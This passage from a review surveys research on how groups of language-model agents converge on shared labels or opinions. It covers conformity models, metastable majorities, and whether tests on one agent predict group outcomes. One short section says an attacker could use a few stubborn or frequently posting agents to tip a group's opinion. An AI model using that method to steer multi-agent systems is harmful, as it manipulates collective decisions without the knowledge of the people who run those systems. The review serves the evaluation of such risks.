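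Tanaka then adds a small bias *h*, which multiplies the odds that a speaker says "A" by e^*h*. Chance and bias now compete. In a group of *N* agents, each message moves the average belief by at most α/*N*. Random moves partly cancel, so chance alone needs roughly *mN*²/α² messages to bring the group to agreement. The bias always pushes the same way and needs only about *N*/(α*h*). Dividing the first number by the second gives *mNh*/α, and this ratio determines the result:

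probability that A wins ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−*mNh*/α)).

A larger group or longer messages make the bias more decisive. A higher adaptation rate makes it less decisive, because each chance choice has more influence. The change from drift to selection occurs at around *N* = α/(*mh*), where the favoured label wins 73% of the time.

### A bias too small to measure

Suppose each message contains one word (*m* = 1), α is 0.5 and *h* is 0.01. An agent with an even belief would say "A" 50.25% of the time and "B" 49.75%. A tester would need roughly 150,000 samples from one copy to expect a 95% confidence interval to exclude an even split, whereas the single-agent test of the letters Q and M used 10,000.

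| Copies in the group | A wins, by Tanaka's formula | A wins, allowing for differences between agents |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 54% | 52% |
| 50 | 73% | 62% |
| 800 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The last column corrects for the formula's assumption that the agents' beliefs stay close together, which works best when α is small. At α = 0.5, the beliefs spread out, and a speaker that is nearly certain of B will say "B" despite the bias. Allowing for this multiplies the exponent by about 1 − α, which brings the smaller groups closer to a lottery but hardly changes the result for 800 copies.

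Because the bias *h* is fixed, this model, like the classic naming game, cannot explain a reversal.

### Tests on GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5

Tanaka tested the theory on groups of 2 to 32 copies of GPT-4o and, separately, Claude Haiku 4.5. The copies repeatedly named an object using one of three made-up labels, and each remembered the last ten labels it had heard. They earned no points for matching, unlike in the letter game.

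The theory predicts that the number of messages needed for agreement grows with the square of the group's size, and that early movement towards agreement slows at the same rate. Both models came close to these predictions, but there were only five runs for each size, and the times to agreement exclude runs that ended without agreement. In another test, four copies of GPT-4o sent between one and four labels at a time. Early movement towards agreement slowed roughly in proportion to the number of labels, as predicted.

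These tests measured how fast groups agree, which is weak evidence of whether a bias decides the winner. The evidence on that comes from groups of GPT-4o copies choosing between "Dog" and "Cat". The winner varied from run to run with eight copies, but "Cat" won consistently with 800. The theory predicts this change, but Tanaka demonstrated it with only one model and one pair of words. Tanaka also estimated α from the groups' behaviour, so the experiments don't show that measurements on a single copy could have predicted the results.

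### From three copies to ten thousand

Flint and colleagues provide broader evidence on which option wins. They varied the group size in their simulated naming games for all eleven word pairs and all four models. One pair was "White" and "African", and a single copy of GPT-4o is neutral between the two.

| Copies of GPT-4o | Runs won by "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
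| 1,000 | 100% |

The increase is slower than Tanaka's formula suggests. If the formula is fitted to the result for ten copies, it gives 99.99% for 100. Much of the gap is probably because agents in the naming game tend to repeat a word that has just matched, so a chance lead can become permanent before a bias has had much time to act. Chance leads, as a share of the group, shrink only with the square root of its size, like the margin of error in an opinion poll. A rule based on that square root, fitted to the same result, gives about 97% for 100 copies, which is much closer to the actual result.

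For every model and word pair, once the number of copies passed some threshold, every run that reached agreement ended on the same word. The threshold was two copies for Llama 3.1 choosing between "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for QwQ-32B choosing between "Black" and "White". Rare exceptions are still possible, since even 1,000 runs without one are compatible with an exception rate of up to 0.3%.

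Group size can also change which word is the favourite. Llama 3.1's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appears only in groups of six or more, so a developer who tested five copies instead of one would still miss it. Flint and colleagues checked this pair, among others, against groups that called the model directly, with 20 runs at each size they tried.

The reversal happens partly because small groups often agree within a few rounds, so the agents' first choices, which they make with an empty memory, have a lot of influence. Larger groups stay divided for longer, so the agents' responses to mixed histories have time to overturn the early lead. The single-agent test measures the agents' preference when their memory is empty, which matters most in small groups.

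In somewhat larger groups, the typical number of rounds to agreement grows with the logarithm of group size, whereas under pure drift in Tanaka's model it grows in direct proportion. Going from 100 copies to 10,000 would double the time under logarithmic growth but multiply it by 100 under drift. As groups grow, runs that end on the less favoured word start to take longer than the others and eventually stop occurring.

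### Where a large group ends up

Flint and colleagues used a mean-field theory to explain why the outcome becomes certain. This approximation treats the group as so large that chance no longer matters. It tracks 1,365 numbers rather than individual agents. Each number, *x*ₖ, is the share of the group that has one possible memory, *k*.

An agent with memory *i* meets one with memory *j* with probability *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ. The model's response function gives the chance that each of them says either word, and the two words they say determine their new memories. Let *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) be the probability that the first agent comes away with memory *k*. Then

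rate of change of *x*ₖ = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*).

The double sum counts agents acquiring memory *k*, and the −*x*ₖ term counts agents whose next interaction replaces that memory. The equation always leads to the same result from a given starting point.

A fixed point is a state in which none of the shares change. Complete agreement is a fixed point if agents who remember only one word always say it again. It is stable if the group returns to agreement after a few agents acquire different memories, and unstable if the disturbance grows. Each stable fixed point has a basin of attraction, which is the set of starting states that lead to it.

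| Model and word pair | Stable agreements | Result for a large group starting with empty memories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, White / African | both words | settles on "African" |
| Llama 3.1, straight / gay | "gay" only | settles on "gay" |
| Llama 3.1, less / more | neither word | stays mixed |

Groups of GPT-4o agents could sustain agreement on either "White" or "African". Agents with empty memories start in the basin for "African", so a large group settles on that word. In a group of three, a few chance matches can move the agents into the basin for "White". In a group of 1,000, chance moves the shares much less, so the group follows the path the equation predicts. With Llama 3.1, a large group could not stay on "straight" even if it began close to full agreement on that word.

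The approximation assumes that any agent can meet any other, so it does not cover networks with fixed neighbours.

### When every copy sees the whole group

An agent in the naming game remembers at most five rounds, so its prompt doesn't get longer when the group grows from ten agents to 10,000. Other systems show each agent everyone's opinion, so the prompt grows with the group.

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) studied this second arrangement in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*. Agents with no memory took turns reading a list of every other agent's opinion, "k" or "z", and choosing which to support. The researchers randomly swapped the two names to cancel any preference for either one, so the experiment shows whether a group agrees but not which option it favours.

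For most models, one formula described the choices well:

probability of choosing k = ½ [1 + tanh(β*d*)].

Here *d* is the share of the group supporting k minus the share supporting z, and β is the "majority force". At β = 0 the agent chooses at random. At β = 1 its chance of choosing k roughly matches a small majority's share, so it chooses k about 60% of the time when 60% of the group supports k. A small majority therefore grows only if β is above 1.

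Complete agreement requires a stronger majority force, β, because even in an almost unanimous group, each agent still picks the other opinion with a probability of about e^(−2β). To keep the expected number of dissenters below one, β must exceed about half the natural logarithm of *N*, or 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. The required force therefore rises with group size, while the measured force fell in most models as the list of opinions grew longer. The two are equal at a critical group size, beyond which the time to full agreement grows exponentially. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest group they tested.

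De Marzo and colleagues concluded that the social framing of the prompt, rather than an inability to count, limited the weaker models' ability to follow a majority. They tested counting by asking the models for the more frequent letter in a plain sequence. With 501 letters in nearly equal numbers, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time and GPT-4o 76%, and accuracy did not fall rapidly as the sequences grew. Yet GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to follow majorities even in small groups.

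Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, argues instead that the critical size is a limit on perception. In Itkin's tests, the models followed a 75% to 25% majority in lists of any length, but some followed narrow majorities less reliably as the lists grew. When Itkin added the exact tally to GPT-4o's prompt, this decline disappeared. The tally also made the prompt longer and drew attention to the numbers, so it may have done more than help the model read the list.

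Itkin's other check complicates the argument. When asked only which opinion was more common, GPT-4o did no worse on longer lists, much as in the earlier counting test, so it could evidently find a narrow majority in a long list. Both sets of results would make sense if the model doesn't reliably work out the tally when the prompt asks only for its own choice. In that case, the limit depends on the task as well as on the model's ability to read a list.

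Newer models may not have such a limit. Itkin found no finite critical size for Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 or a DeepSeek chat model. But Itkin used a threshold of β = 1, which is enough for a lasting majority, whereas De Marzo and colleagues required complete agreement. The DeepSeek model's β stayed at about 1.9 at every group size. According to the formula, a large group with that β would sustain a majority of about 97%, but it would rarely be unanimous once it had more than about 45 members. The different thresholds may also explain part of the gap between the two estimates for GPT-4o, 80 and roughly 900.

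*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* also provides evidence that the majority force does not generally decline as groups grow. In groups of 20 to 500 copies of three newer models, the force was similar or higher in the larger groups, while the models' bias towards one opinion tended to shrink. If that pattern is general, larger groups of this kind would more closely follow whichever opinion is ahead, and the models' own bias would influence the result less.

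Agreement can be even harder when the task has more steps. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had agents exchange messages with the whole group to settle on a number, and the agents had no reason to prefer any particular value. Agreement was unreliable even when no agent was trying to disrupt it, and it became less likely as groups grew. Most failed runs stalled or ran out of time, so these groups had no shared answer that could be biased.

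## How does a starting majority affect where the group ends up?

A large enough starting majority can keep a group on an option it would otherwise abandon. This happens when agents follow the majority strongly and their own preference is comparatively weak. If either condition fails, the group returns to its usual choice, whatever the starting majority.

In the naming games, agents began with empty memories, so neither option had a lead. In practice, a new agent may join a group that already has a majority. For example, it may enter a discussion after most of the others have taken a side, or a company may replace its agents one at a time, so that each new model joins a group where the old models' majority is already in place.

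### Two pairs of opinions

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) gave groups of 50 copies of a model different starting majorities. Agents without memory took turns reading a list of everyone else's opinions and choosing which of two opinions to support, as in the earlier experiment by De Marzo and colleagues with neutral options. The prompt offered no arguments and no reward for agreeing. The researchers reshuffled the list and gave the agents new random names each time, so no agent could build a reputation.

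One pair of opinions was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups of Google's Gemma 3 27B agents that started evenly divided consistently settled on "gender self-identification". When 70% of the agents started on "biological sex classification", some of the 25 runs ended there and others switched to "gender self-identification". When 90% started on "biological sex classification", nearly every run ended there.

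The same model behaved differently when the options were "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels". Its groups ended on renewable energy even when almost all the copies started on fossil fuels. The outcome also depends on the model, since groups of Llama 3.1 8B moved towards "gender self-identification" from every starting point.

The researchers use "collective misalignment" to mean that a group stays on the opinion it would not choose from an even start. The label doesn't depend on which opinion is right, and their 100 pairs of opinions include pizza and pasta. Collective misalignment differs from the reversals that Flint and colleagues found, which can happen without a starting majority.

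### Conformity against bias

For almost all of the nine models and 100 pairs, one formula described an agent's choice well:

P(*m*) = ½ {tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1}.

This formula adds one term, *h*, to the formula for neutral options to represent the agent's individual bias. The majority force β is the same. P(*m*) is the probability of picking the first opinion, and *m* is the balance of opinion in the group (the first opinion's share minus the second's). Physicists use the formula for magnets, and *Integrating economic and psychological insights in binary choice models with social interactions* describes a version that the economists Brock and Durlauf used for people's choices.

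Because *m* and *h* are added together, a bias affects an agent in the same way as a majority in the group. An *h* of 0.2 influences an agent as much as a 60–40 majority for the opinion the bias favours.

Suppose β is 2 and *h* is 0.2. An agent facing an even split picks its favoured option 69% of the time. The table shows what happens as more of the group supports the other option.

| Share of the group on the disfavoured option | Chance that the next agent picks it |
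|---|---|
| 50% | 31% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 70% | 69% |
| 80% | 83% |
| 94% | 94% |
| 100% | 96% |

When 70% of the group holds the disfavoured option, the chance that the next agent picks it is slightly below 70%, so support tends to shrink. At 80%, the chance is above 80%, so support tends to grow. The tipping point is about 71.5%. A group that starts well above that point moves to about 94% support and stays there, even though every member would lean towards the favoured option if the rest were evenly split.

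### When the disfavoured option can last

The agents' average choice, on the same scale as *m*, is P(*m*) minus 1 − P(*m*), which equals tanh[β(*m* + *h*)]. The balance of opinion stops moving when it matches that average:

*m* = tanh[β(*m* + *h*)].

In the example, this equation has three solutions. Two are stable: *m* = 0.98, where about 99% of the group supports the favoured option, and *m* = −0.87, where about 94% supports the other one. The third, *m* = −0.43, is the tipping point.

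A stronger bias moves the tipping point closer to the state at −0.87. At some value of *h* the two merge, and for any larger bias only the favoured state remains. To find that value, picture the right-hand side of the equation as a curve and the left-hand side as a straight line. When the two solutions merge, the curve just touches the line, so both have the same slope. The line has a slope of 1 and the curve has a slope of β(1 − *m*²), which gives

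*m*² = 1 − 1/β.

This has a solution away from zero only if β is greater than 1. Putting the negative value of *m* back into the original equation gives the largest bias at which the disfavoured state can survive:

*h*ₘₐₓ = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

For β = 2, the limit is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. The bias of 0.2 is below it, so the group can get stuck. Physicists call such a state metastable, meaning it lasts a long time even though the agents' own preferences point the other way.

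The limit rises quickly with the majority force.

| β | Largest bias *h* | How often an agent with that bias picks its favoured option at an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |
| 4 | 0.54 | 99% |

If agents conform strongly, a strong preference for one option therefore does little to stop a starting majority from keeping the group on the other. At β = 3, a majority could do this even if the members would pick their preferred option about nine times in ten when the group was evenly split. By contrast, the people who judged blue and green dots in the earlier experiment had a β of about 0.46 on this scale. Their networks amplified a bias, but a starting majority among them would have faded.

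### How many pairs fall inside the limit

For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs had values of β and *h* that allow a metastable state. The figure was about 60% for a small version of Gemini 2.5 and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. Smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B had fewer such pairs because they followed the majority less.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues then checked whether the calculated boundary predicted how groups behave. They chose 20 pairs at random for each of the nine models and ran each pair ten times, starting with 95% of the agents on the disfavoured opinion. The boundary separated the pairs correctly. Groups inside it tended to keep the disfavoured opinion, and groups outside it switched to the favoured one. This result is stronger evidence for the theory than the formula's good fit, because a formula can describe single choices well and still fail to predict a long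 series of them.

The percentages are less certain than the boundary. The researchers tested five wordings of the prompt on three models and three pairs. The curve kept its shape with every wording, but β and *h* shifted enough to move some pairs across the boundary. The percentages also depend on which 100 pairs the researchers chose. Most were political, and a model may have much weaker preferences about the choices it makes in its work.

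Changing the temperature between 0.1 and 0.5 made little difference, even though raising it fivefold should cut β to a fifth if temperature acted directly on the choice between the two opinions. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) did find a large effect with a similar equation. Groups of models in a debate quickly turned a weak bias into near-unanimity at low temperatures, but often didn't at high temperatures. One possible explanation is that the reshuffled lists and random names already made the agents' answers vary whatever the temperature.

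Newer models may be more easily swayed by a starting majority. In Itkin's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed even narrow majorities almost perfectly, which corresponds to a very large β. Those tests used neutral options, so they did not measure *h*. But if the two models conform as strongly when they have a preference, almost any clear starting majority could keep them on the majority's option. The nine models behind the percentages answered with their reasoning switched off or set to a minimum, and a model that thinks before answering might give the majority more or less weight.

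### When the cause has gone

A group can stay in a metastable state after the influence that produced it is gone. In one experiment, 35 stubborn agents that always supported "biological sex classification" joined a group of 50 ordinary Gemma agents. The group switched to that opinion and kept it after the stubborn agents left. In a similar test with "renewable energy" and "non-renewable energy", even 225 stubborn agents changed the group's opinion only while they were present.

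The same theory predicts how many stubborn agents it takes to tip a group, since ordinary agents respond to the balance of choices among all the agents they see. With β = 2 and *h* = 0.2, about 20 stubborn agents would tip a group of 50 away from its favoured option. After they left, about 94% of the group would stay on the disfavoured option. Only three agents committed to the favoured option would then be needed to bring the group back, because this example lies close to the boundary. In the experiments, tipping points followed the predictions closely on average, although individual results were scattered. For some pairs, stubborn agents making up less than 10% of the group were enough to tip it.

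An attacker may need fewer agents than that. Each agent reacts to the opinions it sees, so a few agents that post more often than the rest can look like a majority.

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, reached a different result with eight small models. Agents shared their confidence in a claim with one partner at a time, and Dhayalkar used their measured responses to simulate groups of 10,000. Making up to 10% of the agents stubborn moved the group's average confidence by at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and mostly prevented agreement. For the two smallest models, groups that began with an average confidence of 30% ended at the same average as groups that began at 70%. For four others, the starting average still had some effect after 30 rounds. These agents never saw a list of the group's opinions, so seeing a majority could not keep them from changing their views.

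### What a test from an even split can miss

Gemma groups tested only from an even split would repeatedly choose "gender self-identification". More runs would increase confidence in that result but would not show that the groups can also stay on the other opinion. A collective bias measured this way depends on both the group and its starting point.

Testing the agents one by one afterwards would not reveal the problem either. The agents have no memory and their parameters have not changed, so an agent asked for its opinion outside the group would answer just as it did before the group got stuck.

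Strengthening a model's preference for the option its developer wants helps only if it takes *h* past the limit, which is high when β is large. Reducing conformity may be more effective, but it also makes it harder for the agents to agree.

Combining different models is another option. Okawa found that groups made up of GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3 ended up less one-sided than groups of three copies of any one of them. But mixing works best when the models' biases differ, and across the 100 opinion pairs they mostly pointed the same way. A mixed group could still get stuck on an option that all its members are slightly biased against.

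### Less visibility, more evidence and more time

De Marzo described the experiments' basic design as "deliberately minimal", with two options, no memory and nothing at stake (interview with Dolan, 2026, for *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*). The boundary calculated above does not cover cases with a third option, which could split a majority or give agents a compromise.

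Every agent also saw everyone else's opinion. Mathematical work on magnets suggests that it would make little difference if each agent saw only a good part of the group. *Metastability for the dilute Curie-Weiss model with Glauber dynamics* (Bovier, Marello and Pulvirenti, 2019) shows that in very large groups where each pair of members is linked with a fixed probability, a metastable state lasts about as long as when everyone is linked.

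Agents that see only a few neighbours may behave differently. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, placed copies of three small models on a grid. Each copy saw the "yes" or "no" answers of four neighbours and chose its own. In all three models, individual bias far outweighed conformity. The values fitted to Llama 3.1 8B at the lowest temperature imply that an agent would give its preferred answer about 94% of the time even if all four neighbours disagreed. A starting majority for the other answer could not last long among such agents. But "yes" and "no" are hardly neutral words, and a different pair of labels might have produced a much weaker bias.

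Arguments may also weaken a majority's influence. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) assigned opinions to two agents and had them debate topics from climate change to pizza. The agents' opinions usually moved towards the model's default view within a round or two. In most of the six models, that default influenced an agent more than the other agent did. A pair of agents has no majority, so this is only indirect evidence about larger groups.

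Models that can find the right answer on their own can still adopt a group's wrong one. Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, tested models on simple visual tasks, such as finding the line that matches another in length. According to Dolan, the models were always right when they answered alone, but began to give wrong answers when the prompt said that a group had chosen them. They conformed more when the prompt described the others as scientists or judges than as children. The group was invented, so the experiment does not show whether a real group would keep a wrong answer that its members could check.

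Finally, a finite group can escape its starting majority by chance. If enough agents pick the favoured option at about the same time, the group crosses the tipping point and returns to its usual choice. In the example with β = 2 and *h* = 0.2, a group of 50 would take an average of about 145 updates per agent to return to an even split. A group of 100 would take about 1,000, and a group of 200 nearly 50,000. *Metastability in stochastic dynamics of disordered mean-field models* explains that this exponential growth is typical of such systems. A small group with a bias near the limit may therefore escape during a long task, while a large one could remain stuck for as long as anyone runs it.

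## Can a group's behaviour be predicted from tests on one agent?

A group's behaviour can be predicted from tests on one agent in simple settings, if the tests cover everything the agent would respond to in the group. Researchers have measured one agent's choices in thousands of situations and used those choices to predict how 1,000 copies would behave. The predictions were badly wrong when they left out only the number of other agents it could see. If agents write freely, use tools or remember a lot, there are too many situations to measure.

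The successes support a strong objection to blaming single-agent tests for missing collective biases. The usual test gives the agent an empty memory, so perhaps the problem is the missing context and not the missing group. The argument goes like this:

1. Apart from some randomness, an agent's output depends only on its parameters and its input.
2. A tester can recreate the inputs that the agent would receive in a group and measure its responses.
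3. The system's rules determine how one agent's output becomes another's input.
4. A tester who knows the responses and the rules can therefore compute what the group will do.

In the naming game, a group's behaviour can be predicted from tests on one agent. Flint and colleagues simulated groups of many sizes from one agent's stored responses, so even the reversal that appears only in groups of six or more was predictable. Agents aren't told how large their group is, so the same responses apply at every size.

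### Does the same input keep getting the same response?

Copies of a model normally keep the same parameters while they interact, so their responses should stay the same, but a company can change the model behind a name. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies*, asked a model whether to give part of its money to a partner it knew nothing about. It gave about 60% of the time. A few days later, the model under the same name gave about 93% of the time. A report that the partner had kept an earlier donation still made the model less generous, so the direction of this effect was more stable than the rate of giving.

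Randomness limits what anyone can predict about a single group. In El, Paeng and colleagues' *Physics of Agents* (2026), groups of 32 agents exchanged written messages about mathematics problems and political statements for eight rounds. The researchers ran each group four times with the same characters, question and network, and the repeats often ended differently. One might reach a clear majority while another stayed split. Even a perfect table of responses would therefore give only the probability of each outcome, though that is enough to find a collective bias.

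### A prediction that worked

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) tested the argument on simulated social networks of 1,000 agents. Every agent was a copy of Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, instructed to act as a social media user trying to maximise engagement. A few randomly chosen agents began by sharing a political post. Each of their contacts then received a prompt stating how many of the accounts it followed had shared the post and asking whether it would share the post too. An agent that declined was asked again each time another of its contacts shared the post.

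The researchers measured the response function separately. For each combination of *k* contacts and *m* sharers, they asked the model 200 times and recorded how often it said yes, which gives a probability *f*(*m*, *k*). Because agents get repeated chances, the probability that an agent has shared by the time *m* of its contacts have is

F(*m*, *k*) = 1 − [1 − *f*(1, *k*)] × [1 − *f*(2, *k*)] × … × [1 − *f*(*m*, *k*)].

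For example, if an agent says yes 20% of the time when one contact has shared and 50% of the time when two have, there is a 60% chance that it will have shared after being asked at both points.

They put F into a mean-field theory for networks. Let *u* be the probability that a randomly chosen link leads to an agent that has shared. Then

*u* = *s* + (1 − *s*) Σₖ *w*ₖ A(*k*, *u*).

Here *s* is the share of agents that start with the post, and *w*ₖ is the probability that a link leads to an agent with *k* contacts. A(*k*, *u*) is the average of F for such an agent if each of its other *k* − 1 contacts has shared with probability *u*. Applying the equation repeatedly from *u* = 0 shows where the spread stops.

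The predictions were close to how the groups behaved for four posts on three kinds of network. The predictions included the starting share at which a post suddenly reached most of the agents, but two posts spread slightly earlier than predicted.

Baumann and Starnini expected this agreement because the response function described their agents completely. The agents had no memory and gave yes-or-no answers, and only the post and two numbers varied in the prompt. The researchers learned more by leaving out one of the numbers.

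### What happens when a test leaves out the number of contacts

When a fifth of their contacts had shared a post, these agents were much more likely to share it if they had 100 contacts than if they had 10. With 2 sharers among 10 contacts, an agent shared the post at most 1% of the time. With 20 among 100, it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Many theories of how behaviour spreads assume instead that people respond to the fraction of their contacts who have adopted it.

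Baumann and Starnini tried two shortcuts that ignore this difference. In the first, they averaged the responses over every number of contacts found in the network. In the second, they gave every agent the response measured with 155 contacts, the most they tested, much as a tester might use results from one large group. That response can depend on either the fraction or the number of sharers, so they tried both.

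The table covers a network where a few agents have very many contacts. The last three columns give the average error, in percentage points, in the predicted share of agents reached, compared with the prediction from the full response function.

| Post | Starting share needed to reach half the agents | Averaged response | Large-group response, by fraction | Large-group response, by number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
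| Migration must be limited | 6% | 19 | 19 | 65 |
| Migration must be stopped | 13% | 36 | 40 | 44 |
| The police should be defunded | 10% | 30 | 30 | 55 |
| Everybody should have the right to own a gun | 4% | 15 | 15 | 70 |

When the large-group response was applied by the fraction of contacts who had shared a post, it predicted that every post would take over from a starting share of 0.5%. For an agent with three contacts, one sharer is a third of them, and an agent with 155 contacts is very likely to share when a third of them have. When the response was applied by the number of contacts who had shared, it predicted almost no spread, because one sharer among 155 contacts has little effect.

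The averaged response failed for a different reason. It gave every number of contacts equal weight, regardless of how many agents had that number. Most agents in this network had three to five contacts, but the 11% with ten or more accounted for 94% of the average. Weighting by the number of agents reduced the typical error but increased the error in some cases.

No fixed correction would have solved the problem, because the direction of the error changed with the post. Averaging usually predicted too much spread. But on a sparse network, where agents had two contacts on average, it failed to predict that the gun post could spread from 1.6% of the agents to about 73%. An agent with three contacts shared that post 82% of the time after only one of them had, compared with 45% under the averaged response. For the other three posts, the actual rate was at most 23%.

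All these networks had 1,000 agents, so the errors came from missing context, not group size. This supports the objection, but only for one small model, one prompt and four posts. The experiment tests whether group behaviour is predictable, but it does not measure a collective bias, because sharing a post is not a choice between equivalent options.

### Influence from one agent and from several

Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, found that measuring how much one agent influences another and adding up the effects can rank models in the wrong order.

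Yang first measured the influence of a single neighbour. An agent with an opinion between 0 and 100 saw a neighbour's opinion and then gave its own again. Yang varied the neighbour's opinion and fitted a straight line to the agent's answers. The slope, which Yang calls the coupling gain, is 0 if the agent ignores its neighbour and 1 if it moves all the way to the neighbour's opinion.

Yang then measured how far an agent moved when it faced a group that argued in ordinary sentences, and ran discussions in the same format among six copies of each model.

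| Model | Influence of one neighbour | Influence of a group | Final spread of opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.43 | about 0.01 | 59 to 76 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.28 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.25 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 3.0 |

The one-neighbour test suggested that DeepSeek's groups would agree most readily and Claude's least, but the reverse happened. The group test correctly separated the two models whose groups converged from the three whose groups stayed divided. It did so again on sparser networks, in groups of ten and with uneven starting opinions.

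The two tests differ in format as well as in the number of neighbours, since the first used bare numbers and the second used arguments. Format alone has an effect. When a single neighbour gave an argument instead of a number, its influence on GPT-5.5 rose from 0.18 to 0.35, while its influence on DeepSeek fell from 0.43 to 0.27. But format cannot explain everything, because DeepSeek still changed its answer noticeably in response to one neighbour's argument and hardly at all in response to a group's arguments.

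In standard models of opinion, where the effects of neighbours add up or average out, an agent that yields to one neighbour should yield at least as much to several who agree. DeepSeek does not behave this way. Across 15 language models, the influence of one neighbour and the influence of several who agree tended to run in opposite directions, though Yang notes that chance could explain this trend (*p* = 0.07).

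The evidence that group influence predicts agreement is stronger. Across 16 models, copies of the models that shifted more in response to a group in the test disagreed less at the end of their own discussions, with a correlation of −0.70. This accounts for about half of the variation between models, so a forecast for any one model can still be wrong. Mixtral-8x22B, for example, shifted a lot in the test, but its copies stayed divided in their discussions.

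Yang's group test is still a test of one agent, so it supports the argument for adding context. It also shows that a tester cannot always build that context from simpler pieces.

Adding up separate effects sometimes works. Wu and Xiao multiply how often a piece of information reaches an agent by how much it changes the agent's decision, then sum over all the routes by which information travels. In a society of eight agents playing the donation game, the sum exactly matched the total effect, excluding the final round. It also matched with 64 agents, but that test was much easier because reports about selfish partners reached none of the 945 decisions, so both totals were zero. Wu and Xiao make no forecast for the group if the routes affect one another.

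They also found that equivalent descriptions can produce different responses. When a prompt gave the number of people who had complained about a partner, the model's response varied with that number but showed no sign of depending on whether the population was 40 or 1,000. When the prompt also gave the percentage, population size also affected its response. A tester who describes the group differently from how the working system does may therefore measure the wrong response.

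### Averaging or a shared prior?

A group can reach agreement because its members average their opinions, or because each member moves towards an answer that the model already prefers. Yang's check for telling these apart is to start groups from different average opinions and see whether the starting point affects the result. In a simple model,

final average = (1 − κ) × starting average + κ*p*,

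where *p* is the model's preferred answer and κ is the strength of its pull. If *p* is 20 and κ is 0.25, groups that start at 40 and 80 end at 35 and 65. Plotting final averages against starting averages gives a line with a slope of 1 − κ. A slope near 1, with no overall shift, indicates averaging. A slope near 0 means that every group ends near the same answer.

For the claim that the Earth is flat, groups of Claude Opus 4.8 had a slope of about zero. Their average agreement started at 48 out of 100, and a copy asked alone gave about 2, so the predicted fall was 46 points. The observed fall was 46.2.

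Opinions cannot go below 0, which might have distorted this result. Yang repeated the check with facts whose answers lie away from the ends of the scale, such as the percentage of the Earth's surface covered by water. Groups of Qwen3.7-Max moved to about 71 whether they started at 15 or at 90. Groups of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash stayed close to their starting averages.

Yang used the check to re-examine a 2023 paper by Chuang and colleagues, which attributed agreement in groups of language models to a built-in bias towards accurate information. Yang found that four newer models averaged their opinions on debatable subjects like remote work and nuclear power. On settled facts, Claude and GPT-5.5 pulled their groups strongly towards rejecting the claims that vaccines are harmful and that the Earth is flat, but Gemini averaged on these too. The 2023 explanation therefore does not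 hold for models in general, though tests on newer models cannot show why the original groups agreed.

When a shared prior dominates, the answer of one copy with no history predicts the group's answer well. When the agents average their opinions, a tester needs to know the opinions they started with. But a slope near zero does not prove that a prior caused the result. Groups in the letter game repeatedly settled on M although single copies had no measurable preference at the start, so a tester also needs to compare the group's answer with the one a copy gives alone. A straight line is also a poor description of a group with a tipping point.

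### Small errors can grow

Predictions of a group's behaviour use earlier predictions as inputs, so mistakes can accumulate. Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, studied this with 9,455 of the group discussions recorded by El and colleagues. Itkin fitted formulas that predict an agent's next opinion, then used each formula to simulate a whole group.

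Adding the opinions of an agent's neighbours to the formula improved predictions of individual choices in all 16 settings and improved the group forecast in 14. But in one setting with Llama-3.1-8B, the error for individual choices fell from 0.183 to 0.145 on a standard measure, while the error in the group's average opinion rose from 0.421 to 0.531 on a scale from −1 to 1. A formula that ignored the other agents predicted individual choices worst, with an error of 0.224, yet its group error was only 0.171. Itkin chose this example after seeing the results because the contrast was clear, so it shows that better individual predictions can come with a worse group forecast, but not that this is typical.

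In the conformity formula for agents that see everyone's opinion, a small difference in bias can change the forecast for the group. With a majority force of 2, a starting majority can keep a group on its disfavoured option only if the bias *h* is below about 0.27. A group of agents with a bias of 0.25 can therefore get stuck, while a group with a bias of 0.30 cannot. When the group is evenly split, agents with the lower bias choose their favoured option 73% of the time, and agents with the higher bias choose it 77% of the time. Two hundred answers to a single prompt, the number that Baumann and Starnini collected, leave a margin of error of about six points, which is larger than this four-point difference. Measuring other splits would narrow the estimate, but a tester may still be unable to predict the outcome close to a tipping point.

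### Where prediction should work

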